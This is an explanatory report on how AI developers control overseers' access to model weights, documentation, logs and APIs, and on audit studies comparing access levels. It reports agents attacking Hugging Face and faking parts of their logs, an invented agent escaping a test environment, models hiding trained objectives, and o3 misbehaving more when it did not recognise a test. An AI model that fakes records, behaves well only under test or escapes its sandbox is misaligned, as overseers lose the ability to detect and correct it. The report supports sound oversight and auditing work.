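# Who controls overseers' access to AI models, documents and logs

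## What overseers ask AI developers for, and what can happen to the request

A handful of companies build the most capable AI models and hold nearly all the evidence about them. A firm such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google trains a model on computers it controls, tests it with its own staff, and keeps the records of what the model does in use. Anyone outside the company with a duty or a mission to check the model (an overseer) has to ask the company (the developer) for that evidence. The request often goes through an intermediary, such as an evaluation firm, a government institute, a contract or an online portal. Evidence can be blocked, reduced or altered at each of these points.

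Overseers differ most in what they can do when a developer refuses a request. Regulators have legal powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, whose AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act, has been able to order a model off the EU market (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*). Prosecutors can demand evidence. California's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over incidents involving its models, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026).

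Safety institutes depend mostly on developers' goodwill. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test models under voluntary agreements. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that UK AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model in September 2026. UK AISI is not a regulator and had no power to require the company to submit it.

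A legislature can sometimes compel testimony, but a letter from individual members is not legally binding. Outside evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Irregular are private organisations that test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, and they get access when a developer invites them. University researchers usually have the same access as any paying customer.

### Weights, documentation and logs

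Most requests are for three kinds of material. The first is the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Whoever holds them can run the model, study it and change it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes what an auditor can do with this access. The auditor can compute gradients, which measure how the output would change if the input changed slightly, and use them to search for inputs that break the model's safeguards. Without gradients, the auditor has to guess at such inputs and try them. The auditor can also trace the internal signals behind an answer, or fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to find out whether it has a dangerous ability that its refusals hide. Documents can't settle this question, because the developer may not know the answer either.

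Documentation shows what the developer knew and decided. It includes training records, internal test results and board minutes. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, add approval emails, decision logs and records of how the company used its computing power. An auditor can't tell from a model's weights whether a safety team objected to a launch. Documents also improve other tests, because an auditor who has seen the developer's own results can look for what the developer's tests missed and can trace a fault back to a dataset or a choice of method.

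Logs record what a model or its users did, such as prompts, outputs, actions and system events. They are evidence of what happened on a particular day, which rerunning the same model may not reproduce. They sometimes include the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) used about 1,300 such transcripts to investigate how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But agents had faked parts of the record in roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, so an investigator would want to check logs against a separate source, such as records of network traffic.

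### Four kinds of access

People in the field use terms from software testing to describe how much of a model an overseer can see. In the table below, the middle column follows definitions by Brundage and colleagues, and the right-hand column lists techniques that Casper and colleagues match to each kind of access.

| Access | What the overseer gets | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs to a system and study the outputs | Standard test sets, hand-written attacks, attacks worked out on another model |
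| Grey-box | Part of the workings, such as the chain of thought, the probabilities behind each choice of word, or some internal activations | Attacks steered by those probabilities |
| White-box | All activations, the weights and the architecture | Gradient-based attacks, study of the model's internal mechanisms |
| Outside-the-box | Training data and details, source code, documentation, logs, organisational records, versions that do not refuse, custom fine-tuning | Checks on data and method, tests aimed at gaps in the developer's own |

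Grey-box access includes black-box access, and white-box access includes both. Outside-the-box access is separate, so an overseer could have every training document but no way to query the model, or have the weights but know nothing about how the company made them.

Sources define these labels less consistently than the table suggests. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, let black-box access include the chain of thought. They propose three numbered levels, AL1 to AL3, partly to clear up such confusion. Hurel and colleagues include training data in white-box access, whereas *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) says white-box access typically excludes it. So a developer could promise "white-box access" in good faith to an evaluator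 who expected much more.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access, which lets an overseer query a system, as the minimum for any audit because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system under examination. Casper and colleagues agree that queries are useful but argue that they fall well short. There are too many possible inputs to cover, so testing can miss rare failures and deliberately planted triggers, and a developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers while leaving the underlying problem in the model. Queries are therefore necessary but not sufficient. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* goes too far, however, in saying that black-box results are guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice. Brundage and colleagues report that providers under heavy load have swapped in weaker versions of a model without telling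 the evaluator.

Evaluators mostly get black-box access. Brundage and colleagues wrote that, as of January 2026, evaluators rarely if ever received training data, model internals or even basic documentation of training.

### What can happen at each link

An overseer's request to a developer may pass through several intermediaries, and the evidence comes back by the same route. Anyone along that route can use their position to control what gets through. This is gatekeeping, and it takes six forms.

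Refusal is the most obvious way to limit an overseer's access, and delay is nearly as obvious. Delay does the most harm when a launch date is fixed, because a late start then means less testing. Charnock and colleagues note, for example, that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A gatekeeper can also narrow the scope, handing over two weeks of logs when the overseer asked for three months, or one model when the company was running five. An overseer can notice this only if it knows what else exists.

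Alteration is harder to catch because what the overseer receives can still look complete after the gatekeeper redacts a passage, replaces the original with a summary, or updates the model halfway through the tests. A developer that runs the test interface or supplies the laptop can also observe which questions the overseer asks and prepare for them next time, though observation takes nothing away from the overseer directly. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want test environments that prevent the developer from observing the tests. They also report that companies often decline to promise not to train on evaluation data.

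Finally, an overseer may learn something it has no right to repeat. Developers and evaluators usually work under confidential contracts that specify what the evaluator may publish. METR's agreement with OpenAI let the company remove any non-public information from the published report except the broad scope and terms of the work. METR responded by telling readers, in a redaction statement, whether the removals mattered to its findings.

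### One request, two intermediaries

An invented case shows how these losses combine. A developer's coding agent escapes its test environment and gets into a medical supplier's servers. The episode lasts twenty days and leaves 10,000 transcripts, 500 a day. A parliamentary committee wants the logs but has no technical staff, so it asks the national safety institute for help. The institute has a voluntary agreement with the developer but nobody free to read the logs, so it brings in an outside evaluator.

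The developer agrees after three weeks of negotiation. It offers the 5,000 transcripts from the ten days around the break-in, but removes the fifth that involve customer data, leaving 4,000. It refuses to hand over network logs because they would expose the layout of its defences. The evaluator spends a week reading the transcripts on a company laptop that records every search.

The evaluator's contract permits a report with forty excerpts. The developer spends two weeks reviewing it and paraphrases half the excerpts, so the institute receives twenty passages of original log. The institute's own agreement forbids it to share the developer's confidential material, so it takes another four weeks to write a short summary with no excerpts. Ten weeks after asking for 10,000 transcripts, the committee has a four-page summary reporting that the evaluator found no sign of a second break-in.

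Who chose the sample mattered much more than its size. Suppose there was a second break-in, and five transcripts show it. If those five are spread randomly through the 10,000, the chance that all of them are among the 6,000 the evaluator never saw is about 8% (0.6 multiplied by itself five times), so a careful reader would very probably have found at least one of them. But if the second break-in happened on day fifteen, outside the agreed dates, the chance that the evaluator saw none of them is 100%.

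Nobody in this chain lied, and each restriction had a defensible reason. The committee still can't tell at which step the evidence was lost. Pressing the institute for the transcripts would not help, because the institute never had them.

On 10 August 2026, US Representative Greg Casar led 28 members of Congress in asking OpenAI for information about the Hugging Face attack, including the logs (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident*, 2026). OpenAI replied on 31 August without the logs. It referred them to a conference talk, a blog post, technical reports from other companies and the work of outside investigators, including METR. Casar (2026) wrote back that "hand-picked investigators" with six days of supervised access were no substitute for public release. He also complained that OpenAI had limited their investigation to the period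 from 26 June through 13 July, although agents had been using message boards since May. His letter listed unanswered questions, including how often OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission and whether the company had told any government agency.

OpenAI shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts with METR, so independent readers saw much of the evidence, but the legislators had to rely on secondhand accounts of it.

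Anthropic received a similar request about its own incidents and also withheld its logs, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). In a follow-up, Casar asked whether anyone at Anthropic or at Irregular, the security firm involved in the tests, had noticed odd network traffic. A contractor that takes part in testing may also have relevant information to hand over.

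### Reasons to control access, reasons to widen it

The developers' best argument against outside access is that someone who copies a model's weights can run it indefinitely and train away its safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copy. An evaluator with weaker security than the developer's would be an obvious target. Hurel and colleagues sort the dangers of outside access into seven categories, including model theft, stolen credentials and access that outlasts the job, and they list state-backed hackers among those likely to exploit it. Google supported their project, but Charnock and colleagues, who argue for wider access, acknowledge many of the same risks.

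Even limited access can expose trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues explain that an evaluator who sees the probabilities a model assigns to possible words may be able to work out its size and parts of its design, and one who tests for several companies can unintentionally carry know-how between them. Logs raise privacy concerns because they can contain conversations that users never expected a stranger to read. Brundage and colleagues note that privacy law restricts access to some datasets and that export controls may bar foreign nationals from seeing certain information. Providing access also takes staff time, because someone has to prepare the data, supervise the visitors and answer their questions. During an incident, this work is likely to fall to the same people who are trying to fix the problem.

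Developers may also refuse access to avoid embarrassment. Charnock and colleagues list damage to reputation among the risks of wider access, and an outsider can't easily tell whether a refusal is meant to protect security or the developer's reputation.

Overseers want more access because shallow access produces wrong answers. They most fear that tests will miss a danger and the developer will release a model that can do harm. Charnock and colleagues point out that wider access also reduces false alarms, which developers should welcome. It makes cherry-picked results easier to expose. For incidents, METR has asked to run the models involved, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, The Decoder reported. Although Hurel and colleagues pay close attention to security, they cite a 2025 UK government paper that found evaluators struggle to get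 the information they need.

Much of the disagreement is about whether an overseer can have detailed access without being able to take anything away. Charnock and colleagues think safeguards can probably make this possible, through interfaces that let evaluators study a model's internals while the weights stay where they are, and through supervised reading rooms like those used in other industries. For weights, this is not yet fully proven. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial of protected hardware with Anthropic and UK AISI that had covered only small models outside commercial use.

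Developers have a much weaker case for withholding documents. The fear of stolen weights doesn't justify withholding the minutes of a safety meeting, and companies already open confidential files to financial auditors and prospective buyers. The case for withholding logs falls somewhere in between. User privacy is a strong reason not to release customers' conversations but a much weaker reason to withhold the record of an internal test, although the log of a successful hack may contain passwords or working attack code that nobody should publish. Brundage and colleagues would require developers to justify refusing access. If a company doesn't give an adequate reason, they think the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do, with an independent party to settle disputes.

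## What an overseer can learn through an API alone

An overseer can test a model as a paying customer without getting the developer's cooperation, negotiating a visit or signing a special contract. Developers sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send text to a model and get a reply. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* says this kind of testing works on any model, whatever its design, and lets testers easily repeat queries and try situations that haven't yet come up in real use.

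The whole exchange still runs on the developer's systems, though, and the developer can usually see more of it than the tester can.

### The path of a test query

Suppose a university lab has written 3,000 prompts to test how readily a model helps someone break into a company's network.

An overseer needs an account to use the API, so it must give the developer a name and payment details and accept terms of use that may forbid the requests it wants to test. OpenAI's API documentation lists account details, usage statistics and billing information among the data the company collects. By default, OpenAI also keeps prompts, replies and the results of its automated filters for up to 30 days. It doesn't train on API data unless the customer opts in, which eases the worry that test questions will be used to train the next model, but the logs still give OpenAI a record of what the overseer is testing.

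Some customers can arrange for a developer to store none of their prompts or replies, but OpenAI must approve this first. Anthropic was stricter with its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, requiring business customers to accept 30 days of storage, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). It has since offered some organisations a temporary exemption for its Fable models, but it still runs its safety filters on all traffic.

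Both companies say they need to look across requests because attackers spread their work over several conversations. Axios quotes OpenAI's example of a person who asks about a weakness in a company's software and later asks about remote access. The lab's prompts would look much the same. OpenAI has built a system that, in such cases, sends it only a narrow safety signal and not the prompts. That would keep the wording of the lab's tests private, but OpenAI could still learn that the account had been flagged.

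The next obstacle is the rate limit, which caps how many requests an account can send in a given time. The developer can also easily recognise an automated test from the volume and timing of its requests. The testing lab could submit its prompts in bulk, but OpenAI doesn't offer zero retention for its bulk service or its evaluation tool, and both store data until the customer deletes it.

An input filter may block a prompt before the model answers, and the tester would then record a refusal that came from the filter. Anthropic labels these blocks, so a careful tester can distinguish them from the model's own refusals. It also offers a setting that automatically sends a blocked Fable 5 request to another model, Opus 4.8, and marks the reply. A tester who missed the mark would attribute Opus 4.8's answer to Fable 5. Either way, the tester doesn't learn how Fable 5 would have answered without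 the filter, which is what matters if someone steals the weights and can run the model without it.

The model also receives a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the user's message. API customers can write their own, but the developer or a company reselling the model can add text that customers never see. If the model gives a strange answer, an overseer using the API can't be sure whether the model's training or the hidden text caused it, though the developer can examine both.

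OpenAI lists some models under names that include a date, such as gpt-5.5-2026-04-23, and others under undated names, such as gpt-6-astra. A dated name gives the lab something specific to cite and retest, but only the developer knows for certain which weights produced a reply. Outsiders have some statistical tests for detecting whether a different model was substituted.

An output filter may stop the reply, in which case the developer can keep the original while the lab sees only a refusal or a fragment. The lab doesn't see the model's full reasoning either. Anthropic's API never returns the raw chain of thought, only a summary or, by default on many models, an empty field. Customers pay for the reasoning in both cases.

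Anthropic has also blocked several experiments that are useful to auditors, though an ordinary customer may never notice these limits. According to Anthropic's migration guide, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 don't allow prefilling, in which a tester writes the opening words of the model's reply and lets it continue. On some accounts, a tester who edits the part of a conversation that precedes an earlier block of reasoning must drop that block, or the API returns an error (Anthropic explains the change in a support article). Testers also can't switch off reasoning on Fable 5.1 to see how the model behaves without it.

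### How much a clean run rules out

Suppose all 3,000 replies are clean. If the model fails on a fraction p of such prompts, the chance that n independent prompts all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which is the highest rate that would still produce a clean run one time in twenty. For small p, the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 3,000 prompts, it is about 0.1%.

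An upper bound of one failure in 1,000 requests might be good enough for rude replies, but it isn't for instructions that could kill people. A model that gets a million similar requests a day could fail 1,000 times a day and still have a 5% chance of passing the lab's test. To lower the bound to one in a million, the lab would need about 3 million clean replies. At a rate limit of 3,000 queries a day, that would take 1,000 days of testing, or more than eight years if the lab tested 120 days a year.

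The calculation also assumes that the prompts are independent and graded correctly. If the lab wrote 300 questions and reworded each one ten times, and the rewordings always pass or fail together, it has only 300 independent tests and the bound is 1%. A grader that catches only four in five failures raises the bound from 0.1% to 0.125%.

More seriously, the bound covers only the kind of prompt the lab sampled. Casper and colleagues note more generally that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions.

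Queries are much better at proving that a problem exists than at ruling one out. One reply with working attack instructions proves that the model can produce them under those conditions, and the lab can publish the prompt for others to try.

### Looking for hidden behaviour

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 against relying on queries, partly because many black-box attacks begin as white-box attacks. Researchers develop an attack on a model whose weights they have, then try it on a closed one. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed this way. Attacks that use a model's internals can also find strings of gibberish that break its safeguards and that a human tester would almost certainly never try.

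They also give the example of an auditor checking whether a model panders to users' politics, a form of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). With queries alone, the auditor can only collect examples and look for pandering. With access to the internals, the auditor can train a classifier to predict from the model's internal signals whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't using that information. This failure is stronger evidence against pandering than even-handed replies are. Asking the model to explain itself is no substitute, because its explanation may not match how it reached the answer.

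This is a good argument for letting auditors try these methods, but it doesn't establish how much the methods would improve audits. Casper and colleagues mostly survey techniques, and they acknowledge that methods for interpreting a model's internals are imperfect.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues directly compared levels of access in an auditing game. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the scoring system used to train it, and to conceal this objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective then tried to find it, and three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) attributes the difference to access, reporting that a team with the weights and training data found the objective while the team with only API access did not.

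The result supports wider access, but one team's failure is weak evidence. The comparison also changed access to the weights and the training data together, so it can't show which one helped. A team with both might find the answer by reading the data, without looking inside the model. A developer could use this uncertainty to justify offering documents instead of internals, or internals instead of documents.

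Sheshadri and colleagues, including researchers from Anthropic, ran a much larger test, and the result was less favourable to white-box access. They built 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. The researchers counted a run as a success if any guess was right.

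With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which was black-box, raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI model to write varied text fragments, which the model under test continued outside the usual chat format. Two similar tools, which had the model under test write the user's next message or continue a prefilled reply, reached 53.2% and 51.6%. Without the second model to write the prompts, all three techniques did no better than chat, so the improvement came from using the same access more thoroughly.

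White-box tools raised the average success rate on the easiest group of models from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with the strongest training against confession, they did slightly worse than chat. The investigator may partly explain these results, since it often failed to use the evidence its tools found, and a better one might get more from the internals. But on the hardest group of models, no tool of either kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

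This result alone doesn't show that a developer's API is enough, because an auditor with "black-box access" in the experiment may have considerably more freedom than a paying customer. The experiment counts prefilling as black-box, but Anthropic doesn't allow it on Fable 5. The other two successful techniques also need control over the raw text going into the model, which a chat API may not provide.

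### What access, queries and computing power each buy

Goyal and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, asked how far an auditor could make up for limited access with more queries or more computing power. For each of three audit tasks, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job. They varied the probe's access to the model, the number of queries it learned from and its size, and ran every combination 64 times.

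| | Fairness gap | Swapped answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How differently does the model treat two groups? | Did the developer report the model's answer to a different input? | Is the reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B, Qwen 72B |
| Access, from least to most | Prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | Prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | Reply text, word probabilities, six hidden layers |
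| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Anywhere from one to 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 for each model |
| Probe size, in parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

A hidden layer is one of the stages of calculation between a model's input and its output. Seeing one means reading the numbers the model computes at that stage.

For the fairness task, the probe estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, which can range from 0 to 1. For larger probes, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

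An auditor can measure the gap between groups from outside, because it is a property of the model's outputs. The main difficulty is sampling error. If a hiring model approves about half of each group, a simple comparison of 50 applicants per group has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. With 5,000 per group, it falls to 1 point. An overseer running this kind of audit should push for a higher rate limit before pushing for access to the weights.

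The second task concerned a dishonest developer. The auditor sends one input, and the developer returns the model's response to a different input, chosen because it gives the opposite prediction with similar confidence. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

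With only the model's prediction, the probes stayed at about 0.5, regardless of their size or the number of queries. On average, the raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the first layer 0.05. Even full access therefore reached only about 0.69, which left many manipulated answers hard to spot. Going beyond about 100 queries per model helped little. But when the researchers chose the substitute input without matching its confidence, the raw score alone gave near-perfect detection.

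The third task used full-sized language models. A system prompt instructed the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and the probe received the question and the reply but not that instruction. The table gives the largest probe's average AUROC across the four models.

| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Reply text | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
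| The same, plus the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| The same, plus five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

A probe given one hidden layer and 100 transcripts did better than one given 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. Adding the five deeper layers helped very little. Probe size mattered even less. With 3,000 transcripts, a probe 25 times larger scored at most 0.035 higher at any level of access.

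Results varied considerably across the four models. With a smaller probe and 3,000 transcripts, text alone gave 0.78 on Mistral, and full access added 0.21. On Gemma, text alone gave 0.91, and full access added 0.08. Mistral was also the only model where extra transcripts could make up for missing hidden layers. A regulator that set its access rule after testing Gemma would ask for too little access to Mistral.

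These scores came from lies of the same type as those the probe was trained on. Goyal and colleagues then tested three new types. In the first two, a user announced a harmful purpose, and the model either falsely denied knowing the answer to a question or chose a wrong answer. In the third, the model misdescribed its own character. With full access and all the data, average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on these new types.

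More access sometimes lowered the probes' scores. When the lie was a deliberately wrong answer, the score on Llama rose from 0.41 with text alone to 0.57 with word probabilities, then fell to 0.49 with the hidden layers. Scores on Mistral followed the same pattern. The researchers suggest that the probes had learned details specific to the first type of lie. When the probes had access to hidden layers, more training data also lowered their average score on new lies.

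Full access, including a model's internals, still beat text alone for every model and new lie type for which Goyal and colleagues report both scores, though on Llama and Mistral, detection of wrong-answer lies improved only from worse than chance to about chance. But a detector's score on familiar lies is a poor guide to how it will do on unfamiliar ones, and an auditor looking for deception usually doesn't know in advance what form it will take.

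The experiment probably understates what an auditor can do with text. Its probes received only a compressed count of the word fragments in each reply, while a person or a language model would read the reply itself. Goyal and colleagues say that other methods may do better with the same resources. The study also uses "compute" to mean the size of the probe, so it doesn't measure the benefit of using a second AI model to write better questions, which worked for Sheshadri and colleagues.

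### When a model recognises the test

All these methods are less reliable if a model behaves differently when tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that this now happens often enough to make black-box tests unreliable for assessing the danger of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can't easily regain it. A model that can both deceive and recognise a test could behave well for the evaluator and badly after release. Apollo wants evaluators to assume that models always recognise tests and that this always affects the results.

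Its best evidence comes from a joint project with OpenAI on the model o3. When researchers removed passages in which o3 reasoned that it might be in a test, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages in other runs, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Because the two edits moved the rate in opposite directions, the results suggest that test recognition caused the changes, rather than some unrelated effect of editing the model's reasoning. An outsider who saw only the 13.2% rate would have underestimated the problem by nearly half.

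Reading the chain of thought reveals only some of the cases in which a model recognises a test. Apollo cites a study of the model Mythos Preview in which Anthropic found signs of unspoken test recognition in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned it in its reasoning in only 0.8%. A different Anthropic method found unspoken signs 16% of the time. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked to test recognition in two models, some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

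Apollo therefore asks for the raw chain of thought, the ability to fine-tune, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, and the model's internal activations. If a developer has a tool that suppresses a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, Apollo wants outside evaluators to have an equivalent. Apollo evaluates models for the leading developers, so it has an interest in better access, but much of its evidence comes from the developers themselves.

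The results from Goyal and colleagues support giving overseers access to some hidden layers, but they give much less support to a demand for every layer, at least for spotting lies. A single hidden layer improved lie detection more than thousands of extra transcripts did, so an API that returns only text leaves out useful information. Most of the benefit for lie detection came from the layer nearest the output, although the first layer also helped to catch swapped answers. Access to a few layers, chosen to suit the task, might satisfy many auditors and expose less of the developer's design.

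The poor results on unfamiliar lies are harder for Apollo to answer. Deception that arises on its own may look quite different from the instructed lies in the training data, so a probe that scores 0.99 on instructed lies could fail to detect it. Apollo says the signal in activations is harder to suppress through training than a model's visible output. That may be true, but an auditor still has to know how to interpret the signal.

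Suppressing a model's recognition that it is being tested may also change its behaviour in other ways. When Sheshadri and colleagues altered their models' internal signals to make them more honest, the investigator's success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%, partly because the models confessed to faults they didn't have. Similarly, if a model misbehaves more after evaluators suppress its test recognition, the intervention itself could be the cause. Evaluators would need to make other changes of the same size to the model's internals and check that these don't have the same effect.

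Still, diminishing returns in lie detection don't refute Apollo's main point. Goyal and colleagues measured how well an auditor can read a model's internals, while the o3 experiment depended on changing the model's reasoning and observing the effect. Goyal and colleagues also didn't test whether models recognised the audit, a problem that extra queries can't fix. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, 3,000 more tests of the same kind will just produce more good answers, and the 3/n bound will describe only its behaviour under test. A tester with ordinary API access can try to make prompts look more like everyday use, but has no reliable way to check whether the model still recognises the test.

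Apollo Research goes too far in telling evaluators to assume that a model's recognition that it is being tested always distorts the result. The rates it cites are well below 100%, and such recognition isn't a concern in a fairness audit of a simple classifier. But text-only testing isn't enough on its own to support claims that an advanced model won't deceive its overseers. A developer could grant all the access Apollo requests without handing over the weights.

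## Research portals and access programmes run by the companies themselves

Developers run programmes for outside researchers, but most offer little beyond free use of the ordinary API. The company decides who may apply, approves applicants, chooses which models or data to offer, limits what researchers may take away and can end the arrangement.

OpenAI's Researcher Access Program, a typical case, requires applicants to hold a post at a university, another research organisation or a nonprofit that does research. They must also be based in a country where OpenAI offers its API. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, the company checks that applicants are genuine and that their proposals fit its priorities for the programme. It reviews applications every three months, and successful applicants wait four to six weeks after that for their API credits. A researcher who just misses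 the March review could wait until August, by which time OpenAI may have replaced the model they wanted to study. Researchers who change university can't take their credits with them and have to apply again.

Anthropic gives credits for safety and alignment research, and has a separate programme for scientists who use Claude in their own fields. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* caps the science credits at $50,000 per project, fifty times what OpenAI offers people who study its models' risks. Companies less often give outsiders access to a model before its release. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024) set the conditions for one round of early access.

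| Programme | Open to | What it provides | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Affiliated researchers and research nonprofits | Up to $1,000 of credits on public models, valid for a year | Usual usage policies; researchers can appeal a suspension |
| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | AI safety and alignment researchers | Free credits | No unreleased or experimental models |
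| Anthropic AI for Science | Researchers in any scientific field, mainly biology | Up to $50,000 of credits per project | Usual usage policy, even for red-teaming |
| OpenAI early access, December 2024 | Safety researchers | API access to forthcoming models, including o3-mini | Safety research only; OpenAI may read prompts and withdraw access |

Approved researchers must still follow the terms of use. Anthropic tells its science grantees that it makes no exception for red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses). Its enforcement staff act whenever an organisation's prompts reach a certain rate of violations. Almost every prompt in a study of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) is a violation, so a researcher is more likely to lose the account over a thorough study than over a superficial one.

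Deeper access has mostly come by invitation or because a company published a model's weights. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) compared seven developers. Anthropic had given one outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, employee-level access. OpenAI sold a fine-tuning service to the public. DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu AI had released the weights of their best models, while Google and xAI had released only the weights of weaker models. Anyone can study downloaded weights without the developer's permission, but the weights contain no record of how people use the model.

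### Anthropic's pilot with usage data

Usage data is hard to get by any route. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 developers on what they disclose and found usage among the most opaque topics. An overseer can't collect usage data through an API, because it consists of other people's conversations.

In 2026 Anthropic let a Stanford lab, an Oxford lab and METR study people's conversations with Claude. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the pilot. Anthropic believes no AI company had given outside groups this kind of access before. It chose the three groups for expertise it lacked, and because it already knew them and trusted them to put up with a rough first version.

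Each group wrote questions about roughly 250,000 conversations, such as whether Claude pushed back on the user. Claude read the conversations and answered the questions. Software then sorted similar answers into clusters, Claude described each cluster, and the system dropped clusters with too few conversations or accounts. The researchers received the descriptions and counts but never saw the conversations.

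Anthropic's staff read every cluster before passing it to the researchers. They redacted or removed 1.8% to 3.3% of the open-ended clusters in each study, covering 3.0% to 4.3% of conversations, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026). They also withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because they suspected its wording had produced misleading clusters. Anthropic told the researchers what it had changed and why, and published the data they received.

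Those shares are small, but the safety redactions targeted descriptions of how users got around Claude's safeguards. An overseer checking the safeguards would want those descriptions. They could teach attackers, which is a good reason to keep them out of a public dataset but a weaker reason to withhold them from three groups that Anthropic had chosen for their trustworthiness.

The groups chose their own questions, and Anthropic's contracts left them free to publish unwelcome findings. Stanford's lab found that people used Claude for consequential tasks in more than half of conversations, although earlier research had suggested that they mostly kept such work for themselves. This is useful evidence about users but weaker evidence about Claude, because Claude also analysed the conversations. When Anthropic first tested the tool, about 3% of conversations didn't clearly match their cluster's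 description, but that test covered only conversation topics. Nobody had validated the tool on questions about the model's behaviour. Anthropic warns that the tool tends to overstate problems, and that Claude will report a fault in every conversation if the question requires it to name one.

Researchers couldn't read the conversations to catch such errors. They could only try out their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, and some questions that worked there failed on Claude's traffic, which is less casual. The pilot also excluded business and API customers, so its results don't cover how Claude behaves inside companies' own software.

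Anthropic had good reason to protect its users, but the safeguards made the work slow and expensive. It gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify someone from the data, and they failed. Anthropic hasn't yet decided how far to expand the work.

### Terms of use and the safe harbour proposal

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues examined seven developers and found that leading companies' terms of use forbade many standard safety tests. A company could close the account of anyone who ran these tests, or sue them. The researchers knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended co-author Reid Southen, an artist who had shown that its image generator reproduced copyrighted work.

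The paper leaves out most of the other cases to protect the researchers involved, so it doesn't show how common suspensions were. It also relies on informal conversations with people who had gone ahead with safety research. People who had been too worried to start wouldn't be in that sample, so the paper could miss much of the harm.

Under a proposed legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. In the US, the main legal threats to researchers are the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which covers breaking digital locks. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking. In return for protection, researchers would report flaws promptly,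 leave private data alone and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The promise would cover only civil claims, because a company can't waive criminal law.

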